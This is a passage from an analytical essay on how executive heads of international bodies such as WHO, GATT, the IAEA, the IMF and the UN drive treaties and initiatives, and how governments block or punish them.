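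Governments put off the hardest question, how to exchange dangerous viruses and bacteria for the products that companies make from them. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of vaccines, tests and medicines in return for sending samples and genetic data quickly. Richer countries with large drug industries want fast access with few conditions. The agreement sets a target for participating manufacturers to reserve 20 percent of their output in a pandemic for WHO to distribute, half of it as donations. An annex is to settle who must take part and on what terms.

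No government can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex, and 60 must ratify it before it takes effect. By contrast, governments could join the Vienna Convention on ozone while they were still arguing about limits. The pandemic agreement's stricter rule protects the countries that supply samples, because richer governments can't accept the rest of the agreement and leave the annex unfinished. But it also lets a dispute over the annex delay everything else.

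The annex was due in May 2026, but on 1 May negotiators agreed to ask for more time. The Bureau's own drafting had become part of the dispute. In *WHO*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026) accused the Bureau of producing a text in March that served only the European Union and other rich countries. African governments have since proposed a rival design in which countries or regions keep the samples and data, and manufacturers must sign contracts before using them.

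Tedros has been left to urge delegates on. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that he told them on 2 November that they did not need "a perfect system for all time". Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced a deal, although the chairs reported good progress in November, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Three more rounds will follow before the new deadline in May 2027, three months before Tedros's second and last term ends.

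### Trade: Arthur Dunkel fills the gaps

Arthur Dunkel, a Swiss trade official, did what Tedros could not. From 1980 to 1993 he ran the secretariat of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that limits import duties. In 1986 its members opened the Uruguay Round to extend the rules to farming, services and intellectual property. Ministers meant to finish in Brussels in December 1990, but the talks collapsed over European farm subsidies.

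Dunkel restarted the negotiations and took over the group on agriculture. On 20 December 1991 he issued a draft of the whole agreement, more than 400 pages long. Most of it recorded what negotiators had settled. Where they had not agreed, Dunkel and the chairs of the negotiating groups decided for them, and he asked governments to judge the package as a whole. The draft left out the lists in which each country sets its own tariffs and says which service markets it will open, because Dunkel could not supply them.

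| Subject | Dunkel's draft, 1991 | Agreements of 1994 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farm tariffs | Average cut of 36 percent | The same |
| Spending on farm export subsidies | Cut of 36 percent | The same |
| Volume of subsidized farm exports | Cut of 24 percent | Cut of 21 percent |
| Other support to farmers | Cut of 20 percent, product by product | Cut of 20 percent in the total, with some direct payments exempt |
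| Rulings in trade disputes | Stand unless every member rejects them | The same |
| New organization | Multilateral Trade Organization | World Trade Organization (WTO) |

The rule on disputes was a large change, because under the old system any government, including the one that lost, could block a ruling. The chapter on intellectual property, which obliged poorer countries to grant patents on medicines, was also adopted almost word for word.

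Hardly anyone welcomed the draft. European governments rejected its farm section, and Indian farmers held mass protests against "Dunkel". But nobody produced a rival text, and the argument narrowed to a few changes. The biggest came in November 1992, when American and European negotiators agreed at Blair House in Washington to soften the farm cuts, as the table shows. The United States opposed a new organization until the last days of the talks, then accepted it under a different name.

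Dunkel left in mid-1993 with the round unfinished. Peter Sutherland, an Irish former European commissioner, closed it on 15 December 1993, the last day President Clinton could use a special procedure to get trade deals through Congress. Dunkel's deadlines had passed without effect, but governments would have lost the American market concessions they had bargained for if they had missed this one. Ministers signed the agreements in Marrakesh in April 1994, and the WTO opened in January 1995.

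The United States and the European Community could have stopped Dunkel at any point, and his draft became law only after they had settled their quarrel over farming. Both wanted an agreement by then, so there would probably have been one without him. But he shaped its contents by setting most of the farm percentages, and governments with strong reasons to change them changed only a few. The dispute system lasted until the United States, the most powerful member, turned against it. From 2017 it blocked new appeal judges, and in December 2019 the appeals body could no longer hear cases.

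### Nuclear inspection: Blix and the 1997 protocol

From 1981 to 1997, Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer and former foreign minister, headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear programmes. Iraq had joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave the inspectors much wider rights there. Within months they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at a site they had visited for years.

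Blix's staff divided their response into measures the agency could already take and measures that needed governments' consent. In February 1992 the 35-state Board of Governors confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of places a state had not declared. The agency tried this in North Korea a year later, but North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty, which showed that requesting single inspections on suspicion was a weak tool.

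In December 1993 the secretariat began Programme 93+2, a two-year review that tested new methods with the help of volunteer governments. It then gave the Board two lists of measures. The agency could adopt measures on the first list, such as wiping surfaces for traces of uranium at places inspectors already visited, under existing agreements, and the Board let it start in June 1995. Those on the second list needed new legal rights, so the secretariat drafted a protocol. Governments that disliked the protocol could approve the easier measures without conceding anything, and the agency had some results to show while they negotiated the rest.

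A committee open to all member states worked on the secretariat's draft from July 1996 to April 1997. Countries with large civilian nuclear industries, including Germany and Japan, worried about cost and commercial secrets. They secured rules that let a state shield sensitive equipment during a visit and barred inspectors from checking the new declarations mechanically or systematically. The Board approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997.

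A state that accepts the IAEA's Additional Protocol must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to factories that make centrifuge parts, including research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can take samples to look for undeclared work.

Each state decides whether to accept the protocol. By 2025 it was in force in more than 140 states, but the states of most concern can stay out or leave. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021.

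The discovery in Iraq made governments willing to act. Blix did not create that willingness, and American intelligence had guided his inspectors to some of the sites. But governments could then have settled for special inspections, which the Board confirmed within a year. The secretariat kept the subject under discussion for five more years and had a draft ready when governments agreed to negotiate.

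### Sovereign debt: a bankruptcy procedure that governments refused

No court can declare a country bankrupt. If a government cannot repay its bonds, it must ask the holders to accept less, and any holder who refuses can sue for the full amount. In 2000 a New York investment fund, Elliott Associates, made Peru pay about $58 million on debt the fund had bought for about $11 million. If many holders expect to do as well, nobody agrees to a reduction and the crisis drags on.

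On 26 November 2001 Anne Krueger, second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), proposed a process for sovereign debt crises modelled on company bankruptcy. A country in trouble could get temporary protection from lawsuits while it negotiated, a large majority of creditors could bind the rest to a deal, and anyone who lent new money during the talks would be repaid first. In the early version the IMF would have decided when a country qualified. Banks and investors objected that the IMF itself lent to these countries, so by late 2002 its staff had proposed leaving that decision to a 75 percent majority of creditors and having an independent panel settle disputes.

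The plan required amending the IMF's founding treaty, which takes the consent of three-fifths of the members, together holding 85 percent of the votes. Votes follow financial contributions, and the United States held about 17 percent, enough to block any amendment alone. Paul O'Neill, the US Treasury Secretary, was at first sympathetic to a bankruptcy procedure. His under-secretary John Taylor preferred to leave the matter to the contracts between borrowers and lenders, and in April 2002 called for new clauses in bonds. Large borrowers such as Brazil and Mexico also disliked Krueger's plan, because they feared that easier default would make lenders charge them more.

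In February 2003 Mexico sold a bond in New York with a clause that let holders of 75 percent of it change the payment terms for all holders. Investors bought it without demanding a noticeably higher return. Two months later the IMF's ministerial committee concluded that going ahead with the amendment was not feasible, which ended the plan. Other countries soon copied Mexico, and such clauses became normal in bonds under New York law.

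IMF management failed to get its treaty adopted, but its draft probably helped to produce collective action clauses in bond contracts. A group of rich countries had recommended the clauses in 1996, and issuers in New York ignored the advice for seven years. They adopted the clauses within months once the alternative was a treaty that investors disliked more. The US Treasury was also pressing for the clauses at the time, so the IMF deserves only part of the credit.

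The clauses solved less than the plan would have. Holders of each bond issue voted separately, so a fund could buy enough of one small issue to block a deal on it. Some holders of Greek bonds did this in 2012 and received full payment. In 2014 an association of bond dealers and issuers published a stronger clause that allows one vote across many issues. The IMF endorsed it, and Argentina and Ecuador used such clauses in 2020. The clauses still do not cover loans from banks or other governments.

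### Who could refuse

The five cases can't be sorted neatly by how they began, because the features that seem to distinguish some of them also appear in others. Tobacco, pandemics and trade used a treaty power or a negotiation that already existed, but the IMF, like WHO, also had an established way to change its rules. Nuclear inspection followed a shock, the discovery in Iraq, but the pandemic agreement followed a far greater one, and Argentina defaulted within weeks of Krueger's speech. The debt plan needed a majority that the United States could deny, but the trade talks worked by consensus, which also gave the United States a veto that it ultimately chose not to use.

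A more useful comparison is what each government could do if it disliked the text.

| Case | Who wrote the main draft | What a government that objected could do | Position now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tobacco | Chairs from governments, with WHO staff | Stay out | 182 parties |
| Pandemics | A Bureau of six government officials, with WHO staff | Stay out later, but hold up the annex now | Not yet open for signature |
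| Trade | Dunkel and the group chairs | Block the whole package, or lose its benefits | Binds all WTO members |
| Nuclear inspection | IAEA staff | Stay out | In force in more than 140 states |
| Sovereign debt | IMF staff | The United States could block it alone | Abandoned in 2003 |

Where an unwilling government could stay out, the others adopted the text and the gaps appeared afterwards, in Indonesia's cigarette market and Iran's nuclear sites. Dunkel's trade package covers everyone because staying out was expensive. The pandemic agreement began as a treaty that governments could ignore, but its rule about signature now lets a determined group hold up the annex.

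Controlling the draft does not predict success either. IMF staff controlled theirs as fully as Dunkel controlled his, and Brundtland got a treaty that other people wrote. Drafting mattered most where governments already wanted some agreement but could not settle its terms, as on trade in 1991 and on inspection by 1996. On debt, the US Treasury came to prefer no treaty at all, which better wording could not have changed.

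The IMF could not have avoided the American veto by offering its procedure only to willing countries. Most of the bonds were under New York or English law, so a treaty without the United States and Britain would have left Elliott and similar funds free to sue in those countries' courts. A tobacco treaty, by contrast, can reduce smoking in Brazil whether or not Indonesia joins.

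## Launching goals, partnerships and funds without a treaty

The IMF's debt plan failed because it needed an amendment that one government could block. Other heads have avoided this problem by avoiding proposals that a parliament must ratify. They start with a speech or report, which they can issue without anyone's permission. A panel of eminent people may then develop the idea, so governments can react before they have to vote. Governments can give political approval in a paragraph or two of a summit declaration, and voluntary donors supply the money. Governments that dislike the result can ignore it or decline to pay.

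Kofi Annan, a Ghanaian who had spent most of his career at the UN, relied on this route as Secretary-General from 1997 to 2006. Between January 1999 and April 2001 he launched four initiatives, with very different results. His predecessor's experience had already shown that a report could not get governments to provide soldiers.

### An Agenda for Peace

In January 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved, the Security Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. The leaders asked the new Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, how the UN could do more for peace. His report, *An Agenda for Peace*, appeared that June. It defined peacekeeping as a UN presence in the field, "hitherto with the consent of all the parties concerned". The word "hitherto" suggested that Hammarskjöld's consent rule might not last.

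| Proposal in 1992 | What became of it |
| --- | --- |
| The long-missing troop agreements under Article 43 of the Charter | Still none signed |
| "Peace-enforcement units", more heavily armed than peacekeepers, to restore broken ceasefires | Never existed |
| A $50 million reserve to start missions quickly | The Assembly created one of $150 million that December |
| A $1 billion endowment, and a levy on arms sales | Never existed |
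| Troops on a border before a war starts | Used in Macedonia from 1992 to 1999 |
| Help for countries rebuilding after a war | Governments created a Peacebuilding Commission, a fund and an office from 2005 |

The proposals that survived required little of governments or left them free to decide case by case. A standing force would have committed soldiers before their governments knew which wars they would fight. The UN tried a weaker version, a list of troops that governments said they could supply at short notice. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Council voted to enlarge its mission there. Nineteen governments had troops on the list, and Boutros-Ghali reported that none of them agreed to send any.

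In a January 1995 supplement to the report, Boutros-Ghali admitted that the UN could not run enforcement operations. He still asked for a rapid reaction force, but had not received one when the United States vetoed his second term. Denmark and several other countries then built a standby brigade, which closed in 2009.

### The responsibility to protect

Annan had run the peacekeeping department during the Rwandan genocide and the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia. In September 1999, a few months after NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's approval, he told the General Assembly that it was unacceptable to stand by during mass killing or to use force without the Council's approval. He proposed no new body or rule. Many governments, especially those of former colonies, thought his argument would give powerful states an excuse to invade weaker ones. In April 2000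 he asked them again "how should we respond to a Rwanda, to a Srebrenica".

Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, responded by setting up a twelve-member commission led by Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat. In December 2001 the commission proposed replacing the "right to intervene" with a "responsibility to protect". Each state would have the duty to protect its own people, and other states would have to step in if it failed. The commission set tests for using force, such as last resort and a reasonable chance of success. It also asked the five permanent members not to veto action against mass atrocities unless their vital interests were at stake.

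Annan had a second panel endorse the idea in 2004 and put it in his own proposals for the UN's 2005 summit. Governments accepted the principle in two paragraphs of the summit's final document, which apply it to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They dropped the tests for using force and the restraint on vetoes. They said they were "prepared" to act through the Council case by case. The American ambassador, John Bolton, had insisted that nobody be legally obliged to intervene.

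In March 2011, after Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, threatened the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out an occupation. The vote was ten to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution is often cited as the high point of the "responsibility to protect" doctrine, but the Council might have acted without the doctrine, because the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone and Gaddafi had few allies. The Council had already authorized force to protect aid in Somalia and Bosnia in 1992, before the phrase was coined.

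NATO kept bombing until Gaddafi's government fell. Russia and China objected that the UN Security Council had agreed to protect civilians, not to overthrow a government, and from October 2011 they vetoed draft resolutions on Syria, beginning with one that only condemned the repression. Since 2011 the Council has not authorized a military campaign against a government to protect its people.

Dozens of Council resolutions repeat the phrase, mostly to remind governments of their duties at home, and in 2021 the Assembly voted 115 to 15 to debate the doctrine every year. Annan's successor, Ban Ki-moon, appointed a special adviser on the subject in 2008, but some governments objected to paying for the post, so the adviser worked for a nominal salary. Judged by the five questions, the doctrine has a text that outlasted Annan, but it has almost no money, and powerful states use it selectively. It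 may have affected how governments justify their decisions more than the decisions themselves.

### How staff wrote the Millennium Development Goals

Annan's staff got more on poverty than he had asked for. In April 2000 he published proposals for a summit that September. John Ruggie, an American political scientist on his staff, led the drafting. Several of the proposed targets came from a list that rich donor countries had adopted at the OECD in 1996. Governments put many of them into the Millennium Declaration, scattered among pages of general promises.

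During 2001, officials from the UN, the World Bank, the IMF and the OECD combined the declaration's targets and the donors' list into eight goals, with 18 targets and 48 indicators. Annan published the result that September as an annex to a report on how to carry out the declaration. The Assembly recommended the report as a "useful guide" but never negotiated the list in the annex.

The officials' choices shaped the goals. The declaration promised to halve the share of people living on less than a dollar a day by 2015, but gave no starting date. The officials chose 1990, so China's rapid progress in the 1990s counted towards the target even though it came before the target was set. They left out access to reproductive health care, which was politically contentious, and governments added it only several years later. The goal on aid, trade and debt, which concerned rich countries, had no deadlines.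 Mark Malloch Brown, then head of the UN Development Programme, later recalled that the officials nearly left out the environment, and remembered it only after he met the head of the UN Environment Programme in a corridor.

In 2005 US ambassador John Bolton tried to remove the phrase "Millennium Development Goals" from the UN summit document, arguing that the United States had agreed to the Millennium Declaration but not to the goals, which international officials had written. Other governments resisted, and the phrase stayed.

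According to the UN's final report on the Millennium Development Goals, extreme poverty in developing countries fell from 47 to 14 percent of the population between 1990 and 2015. Child deaths fell by about half, short of the promised two-thirds. These figures don't show what the goals contributed, so researchers have tested whether progress sped up after the goals appeared. John McArthur and Krista Rasmussen estimated in 2018 that at least 21 million more people were alive by 2015 than earlier trends implied, about two-thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Howard Friedman found in 2013 that many of the indicators that improved faster had started to speed up before the goals existed.

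The two results are more compatible than they seem, because most of the extra lives were saved in child health, AIDS and tuberculosis, where donors also spent large new sums on vaccines and drugs. Aid from rich countries rose by about two-thirds in real terms between 2000 and 2014. The goals helped campaigners demand that money, but so did the spread of AIDS, and some of the increase was debt relief or followed the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The clearest effect was that donors and UN agencies began to organize their budgets and reports around the eight goals.

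The Millennium Development Goals expired in 2015. Governments kept the format that UN officials had invented but wrote the next set themselves, in a working group of the General Assembly, so officials lost control of the contents. The new set had 17 goals and 169 targets.

### The Global Compact

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 1999, Annan invited business leaders to join "a global compact of shared values and principles". Protests against globalization were growing, and he offered the UN's help in defending open markets to companies that respected human rights, labour standards and the environment. The Compact opened in July 2000 with several dozen companies and nine principles. His office added a tenth, on corruption, in 2004.

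A company joins the Compact when its chief executive writes to the Secretary-General and promises to support the principles. It must then publish a yearly progress report, which nobody checks for accuracy. The International Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, had welcomed the Compact on the understanding that it would not become a set of enforceable rules.

More than 20,000 companies now belong to the Compact. In the mid-2000s its office began removing companies that filed no reports, and by early 2011 it had removed about 2,000. These removals were for failing to report, not for misconduct. The office declined to act against PetroChina when campaigners asked it to do so over the parent company's oil business in Sudan during the killings in Darfur. The UN's own inspectors concluded in 2010 that the Compact lacked adequate entry criteria and an effective way to monitor its members.

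Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash followed almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members of the Compact improved more than non-members on superficial measures, such as adopting policies, but did worse than non-members on costly measures that affect how a company operates. An earlier study of the world's largest companies, by Patrick Bernhagen and Neil Mitchell, was more favourable and linked membership to better human rights policies. The findings are more consistent on written commitments than on conduct. Neither study shows exactly what members would have done outside the Compact, since companies choose whether to join, and a firm with a bad reputation has more to gain from the UN's name.

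The Compact does fairly well on the first three of the five questions. Assembly resolutions recognize it, it collects fees and donations, and it has survived two changes of Secretary-General. But it is hard to find a company that would operate differently if the Compact closed.

### The Global Fund: an idea in need of a convener

The Compact did influence Annan's most successful initiative, the Global Fund. *The Grand Decade for Global Health* (Lidén 2013) credits the Compact and a vaccine alliance founded in 2000 with persuading governments that companies and foundations should sit on the fund's board. Lidén advised Brundtland at WHO and later worked for the Global Fund, so he saw much of this from inside but may give WHO too much credit.

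The Congressional Research Service's *The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis, and Malaria* (2005) traces the idea for the fund to a French proposal of 1998, to the US Congress and to Annan. Drugs had made AIDS treatable in rich countries since 1996, but a year's treatment still cost over $1,000 per patient, and donors feared they would have to pay indefinitely. In July 2000 the G8, a group of large industrial countries, set targets for cutting AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. By November several G8 governments wanted to announce a new funding channel, but Japan, which held the G8 presidency, objected.

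Early in 2001, governments agreed on most of the fund's outline but not on who should call a formal negotiation. Brundtland had fallen out with Peter Piot, the head of UNAIDS, partly over whether the fund should cover AIDS alone, and European governments would let neither of them lead. Countries outside the G8 did not want a G8 fund. Fearing that governments would set up the fund outside the UN, Brundtland suggested in early April that Annan call for it and act as convener. Most of the governments involved agreed.

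Annan called for the fund at an African summit in Abuja, Nigeria, on 26 April. In the text, which the United Nations published as *Secretary-General Proposes Global Fund for Fight Against HIV/AIDS and Other Infectious Diseases* (2001), he acknowledged "several exciting suggestions" from others and asked for them to converge. He wanted an extra $7–10 billion a year for the fight against AIDS as a whole, but many people took this to be the size of the fund.

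On 11 May, with Annan and Nigeria's president beside him, President George W. Bush pledged the first $200 million. Early pledges came to more than $400 million, according to a paper by ecbi, a group that trains climate negotiators. France, Britain and the bank Credit Suisse contributed, and Annan donated money from a prize. The G8 launched the fund in Genoa in July. Several rich governments had already been planning a fund for months when Annan called for one, though he later recalled people saying he "was dreaming", according to the Global Fund's official history.

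His contribution was therefore narrower than in the official story, but still important. He was the only convener whom rival agencies, African presidents, activists and most donors would accept. Without him, the G8 would probably still have created something at Genoa, but with less say for poorer countries.

### Why the fund is outside the UN

Annan told reporters that he expected donors, the UN system and groups working with infected people to govern the fund (UN News, *Annan departs Abuja as anti-AIDS summit concludes with call to fight epidemic*, 2001). The Bush administration saw the UN as slow and sometimes hostile, and wanted the World Bank to hold the money, while European governments wanted a formal tie to the UN. Switzerland resolved the dispute by offering the fund the status of a Swiss foundation. WHO agreed to provide administrative services for a limited time, which gave the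 staff UN privileges and reassured Europeans about the accounts.

A working group of nearly 40 people, under Uganda's health minister, designed the rest between September and December 2001. The Global Fund's *Third Meeting of the Transitional Working Group* (2001) records what they decided. The board would have 18 voting seats:

- seven for donor governments, allotted by contribution
- one for foundations and one for companies
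- seven for developing regions
- two for non-governmental organizations

When members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes on both the donors' and the recipients' sides. Each side has nine seats, so four members of either side can block a decision. UN agencies received two non-voting seats.

Countries would apply for money through committees that included officials, charities and companies, and independent experts would judge the applications. The fund would pay in instalments that depended on measured results. That rule made donors willing to accept a fund with few staff and no offices in the countries it funded.

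The White House's *U.S. Leadership on Global Fund to Fight HIV/AIDS, Malaria and Tuberculosis* (2001) presented the new fund as following Bush's principles, which was largely true of the board's make-up. The UN agencies were dismayed because they had hoped to lead a bigger effort and instead got a competitor. Lidén thinks only the Americans and the activists were reasonably pleased.

Gómez and Atun (2013), in *Emergence of multilateral proto-institutions in global health and new approaches to governance*, attribute the fund's openness to the mixed coalition behind it, whereas states alone created the World Bank. Lidén's chronology weakens that explanation a little, because activists pressed their demands about the fund forcefully only at a UN session in June 2001, after officials had settled its outline. At that stage every major party still wanted to keep spending on AIDS drugs to a minimum.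 The activists' larger influence was on what the fund bought.

### What the money did

The Global Fund's board approved its first grants, worth about $550 million, in April 2002. The fund had invested $73.7 billion by the end of June 2026, according to its *2026 Results Report* (2026), and it paid out $3.9 billion in 2025. It supplies 80 percent of all international funding for tuberculosis, 57 percent for malaria and 28 percent for HIV. In the countries where it works, 26.9 million people were taking HIV drugs in 2025.

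The Global Fund reports that the programmes it supports have saved 72 million lives. That total includes lives saved with money from other sources, such as the patients' own governments and separate American aid. The fund also compares actual deaths with those in an imagined world without prevention or treatment, not one where donors spent the same money through other channels. Aidspan, a group that monitors the fund, reported that in 2019 four health economists called the method "obscure" and warned that it risked overstating the fund's effects. Yan, Korenromp and Bendavid (2015), in *Mortality changes after grants from the Global Fund*, had objected that earlier evaluations either did not measure deaths or ignored existing trends. The fund has surely saved many lives, since it buys drugs and nets that work, but nobody can say how many of the 72 million would have died without it.

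Donors can still withhold money from the Global Fund. After the fund's inspector found that some recipients had misused grants, several donors held back money, and in November 2011 the board cancelled a round of applications. The latest fundraising round aimed for $18 billion, but governments and private donors pledged $11.34 billion at a summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, including an unexpected $4.6 billion from the United States, as Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge* reports. France cut its pledge by 58 percent, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*.

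Late pledges raised the total to $12.65 billion by the end of March 2026, according to the Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026). That was 14 percent less than in the previous round, while aid from rich countries fell by 23 percent in one year. By the same date, donors had paid 86 percent of their pledges from the previous round, compared with 92 and 95 percent at the same stage of the two rounds before it.

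### What the Compact lacked

Annan launched the Compact and the fund with a speech each, and both were voluntary and brought in companies. The most obvious difference is that the fund gives out money for a stated purpose. The Compact's income pays for its office, so it has no grants to withhold from a member that breaks its promises. The fund can stop the next instalment, which gives a health ministry a reason to keep records and deliver bed nets.

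Donors were readier to pay billions into a body that no treaty protected because they sat on its board, where they could watch and block the spending. By contrast, the Compact's board is largely advisory, and the Secretary-General appoints it. It also helped that the body could report the number of patients on treatment, which a parliament can understand even when the estimate of lives saved is doubtful. There is no comparable count for "support for human rights".

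These features would not have rescued the Compact. The fund asks rich governments only for money, while the Compact asks companies to change profitable habits. Independent audits and real penalties would have driven away many of the members that most needed checking. Measurement alone seems to have had some effect under the Millennium Development Goals, but progress was clearest where someone also paid for medicines.

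Governments paid into the fund on condition that they controlled the money. As a result, the UN has no vote in the most durable institution Annan helped to start.

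## How governments stop or punish a head who goes too far

Governments usually stop an executive head by doing nothing. No government signed the troop agreements Boutros-Ghali asked for, so they blocked him without a quarrel. But inaction doesn't work on a head who runs something that can act without a new vote, or who keeps raising an unwelcome subject in public. Governments have refused such heads a second term, dismissed them, left their organizations or stopped funding them. The Soviet Union also refused to deal with Hammarskjöld, but he kept his post.

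### The veto on Boutros-Ghali

Boutros-Ghali said in 1991 that he wanted only one term as Secretary-General, then changed his mind. In June 1996 the Clinton administration announced that it would veto a second term, saying he had been too slow to reform the UN's bureaucracy.

The United States had other grievances against Boutros-Ghali. Many in Congress blamed the UN for the deaths of 18 American soldiers in Somalia in 1993, although the soldiers had been under American command. He had argued with Washington over air strikes in Bosnia. In May 1996, against American wishes, he published a report that called it unlikely that Israel had shelled a UN compound in Lebanon by mistake. It was also an election year, and Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, mocked his name at rallies.

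His plans for the UN also counted against him. He suggested in a lecture at Oxford in January 1996 that the UN might raise its own revenue, for example from a levy on air travel or currency trading. Dole and another senator, Jesse Helms, responded with a bill to stop American payments to the UN if it tried to tax Americans.

American diplomats spent months looking for allies against Boutros-Ghali. Richard Clarke, then a White House official, recalled in his memoir that he and Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the UN, called their plan Operation Orient Express because they hoped many countries would join in. No other country joined. On 19 November 1996, 14 of the 15 members of the Security Council voted to give him a second term, and the United States vetoed it. No other Secretary-General has lost the job after a single term.

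African governments then put forward other candidates, partly to avoid losing their region's turn. The United States preferred Kofi Annan, and France opposed him until mid-December. Richard Holbrooke, the American negotiator on Bosnia, later wrote that Annan had in a sense won the job in August 1995, when Boutros-Ghali was travelling and Annan told UN officials to stop using their power to block NATO air strikes.

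In 1999 Congress agreed to pay $926 million of what the United States owed the UN, on condition that the UN did not tax Americans or take any step towards standing troop agreements under Article 43. Both restrictions guarded against ideas of Boutros-Ghali, who had left office almost three years earlier.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

Governments can veto a head's reappointment only when a term ends, but they have also removed a head mid-term. In 1997, José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects countries that have joined the 1993 treaty banning those weapons. Its members reappointed him unanimously in 2000, a year early, but governments removed him with three years left in his term.

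Bustani was encouraging Iraq to join the treaty. Membership would have given his inspectors the right to work there at a time when the Bush administration was considering war over Iraq's supposed weapons. He has since said this was why the Americans wanted him out. The administration denied it and accused him of financial mismanagement, a confrontational manner and seeking roles the organization should not have.

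The United States first asked Brazil to recall him, and Brazil refused. In March 2002 a motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states. The United States then called a special session of all members and made clear that its contribution, 22 percent of the budget, was at risk. John Bolton, the under-secretary of state for arms control, led the campaign.

On 22 April the members dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Russia, China and Brazil voted against. Dismissal required two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so 48 votes were enough, although they came from fewer than half of the 98 governments that took part and only about a third of all members.

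The treaty has no provision for dismissing a director-general. Bustani complained to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that an official whom governments can remove whenever they lose confidence in him is not independent, and that a fixed term exists partly to prevent such removals. It awarded him his salary for the rest of his term and €50,000 in moral damages.

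The ruling changed nothing at the OPCW, where an Argentine diplomat had already held the post for a year. By then the United States had also invaded Iraq, which did not join the treaty until 2009. A tribunal can make a dismissal cost money, but the sum was trivial to the governments that wanted this one. The ruling may deter another such dismissal, since members would now know in advance that it was illegal.

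### Leaving UNESCO

Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, a Senegalese educator, became head of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, in 1974. Developing countries were complaining that a few Western news agencies supplied most of the world's foreign news, and they wanted a "new world information order". M'Bow took up their cause and in 1977 appointed a commission under the Irish statesman Seán MacBride. Its 1980 report called for a better balance in the flow of news.

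Western publishers and governments feared that the agenda would lead to state control of the press, and Soviet support for it strengthened that fear, though the commission had warned against licensing journalists. The Reagan administration also objected to the growth of UNESCO's budget and to M'Bow's management, which critics called autocratic.

The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 after giving a year's notice, and Britain and Singapore left a year later. UNESCO lost about 30 percent of its budget and cut its staff, but M'Bow stayed on as director-general. He sought a third term in 1987 and withdrew only during the voting, when the Spanish biochemist Federico Mayor was about to overtake him. Under Mayor, UNESCO returned to defending the free flow of information.

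Leaving is a clumsy way to punish a head, because it mostly harms the organization and the departing government loses its vote. Britain rejoined UNESCO in 1997, ten years after M'Bow left, and the United States rejoined in 2003. Still, the threat of leaving did shape what UNESCO was willing to promote. A fund for news media in poorer countries, set up in 1980 at the height of the dispute, outlasted M'Bow because Western governments had wanted that kind of practical aid.

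### The American departures since 2025

Since returning to office in January 2025, President Trump has used withdrawal far more widely than Reagan did.

| Body or agreement | Announced | When it takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WHO | 20 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| UN Human Rights Council | February 2025 | At once, as the United States held no seat and could only stop taking part |
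| UNESCO, which it had left in 2018 and rejoined in 2023 | July 2025 | 31 December 2026 |
| UN climate convention | 7 January 2026 | A year after formal notice, so not before 2027 |
| 65 other organizations | 7 January 2026 | Varies, and for many there is no legal exit |

The January 2026 order covers 66 organizations, 31 of them in the UN system. Those 31 include UN Women, the UN Population Fund, the trade and development body UNCTAD, four regional economic commissions and the Peacebuilding Commission. Many are part of the UN itself and have no separate membership to give up. For the UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation and funding as far as the law allows. The United States can stop taking part, but its assessed share of the UN's regular budget still helps fund several of them unless it withholds payment.

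The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) describes Washington as having pulled out of dozens of UN agencies. This is accurate about US participation but overstates the legal change.

The United States' exit from WHO is the most complete. In 1948 the United States reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it paid what it owed for that year. It gave notice but left about $260 million in dues unpaid, so whether it met its own condition is open to dispute. WHO lost its largest donor, which had supplied about 18 percent of its income. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and in late 2025 it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026.

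Few of these departures punish a particular head. The administration accused WHO of mishandling COVID-19 and yielding to China's influence. This was partly a complaint about Tedros, but he remains in office. Most of the 66 organizations on the list deal with subjects the administration rejects, such as climate policy.

### Withholding money

A government that remains a member can still withhold money, and this has worked before. In 1985 the US Congress voted to cut the American share of UN budgets from 25 to 20 percent unless large contributors got more say over spending. The General Assembly refused to weight votes by contribution, but in December 1986 it agreed to seek consensus on the budget, which the Charter allows it to pass with a two-thirds majority. For about two decades afterward, large contributors had something close to a veto over the total budget.

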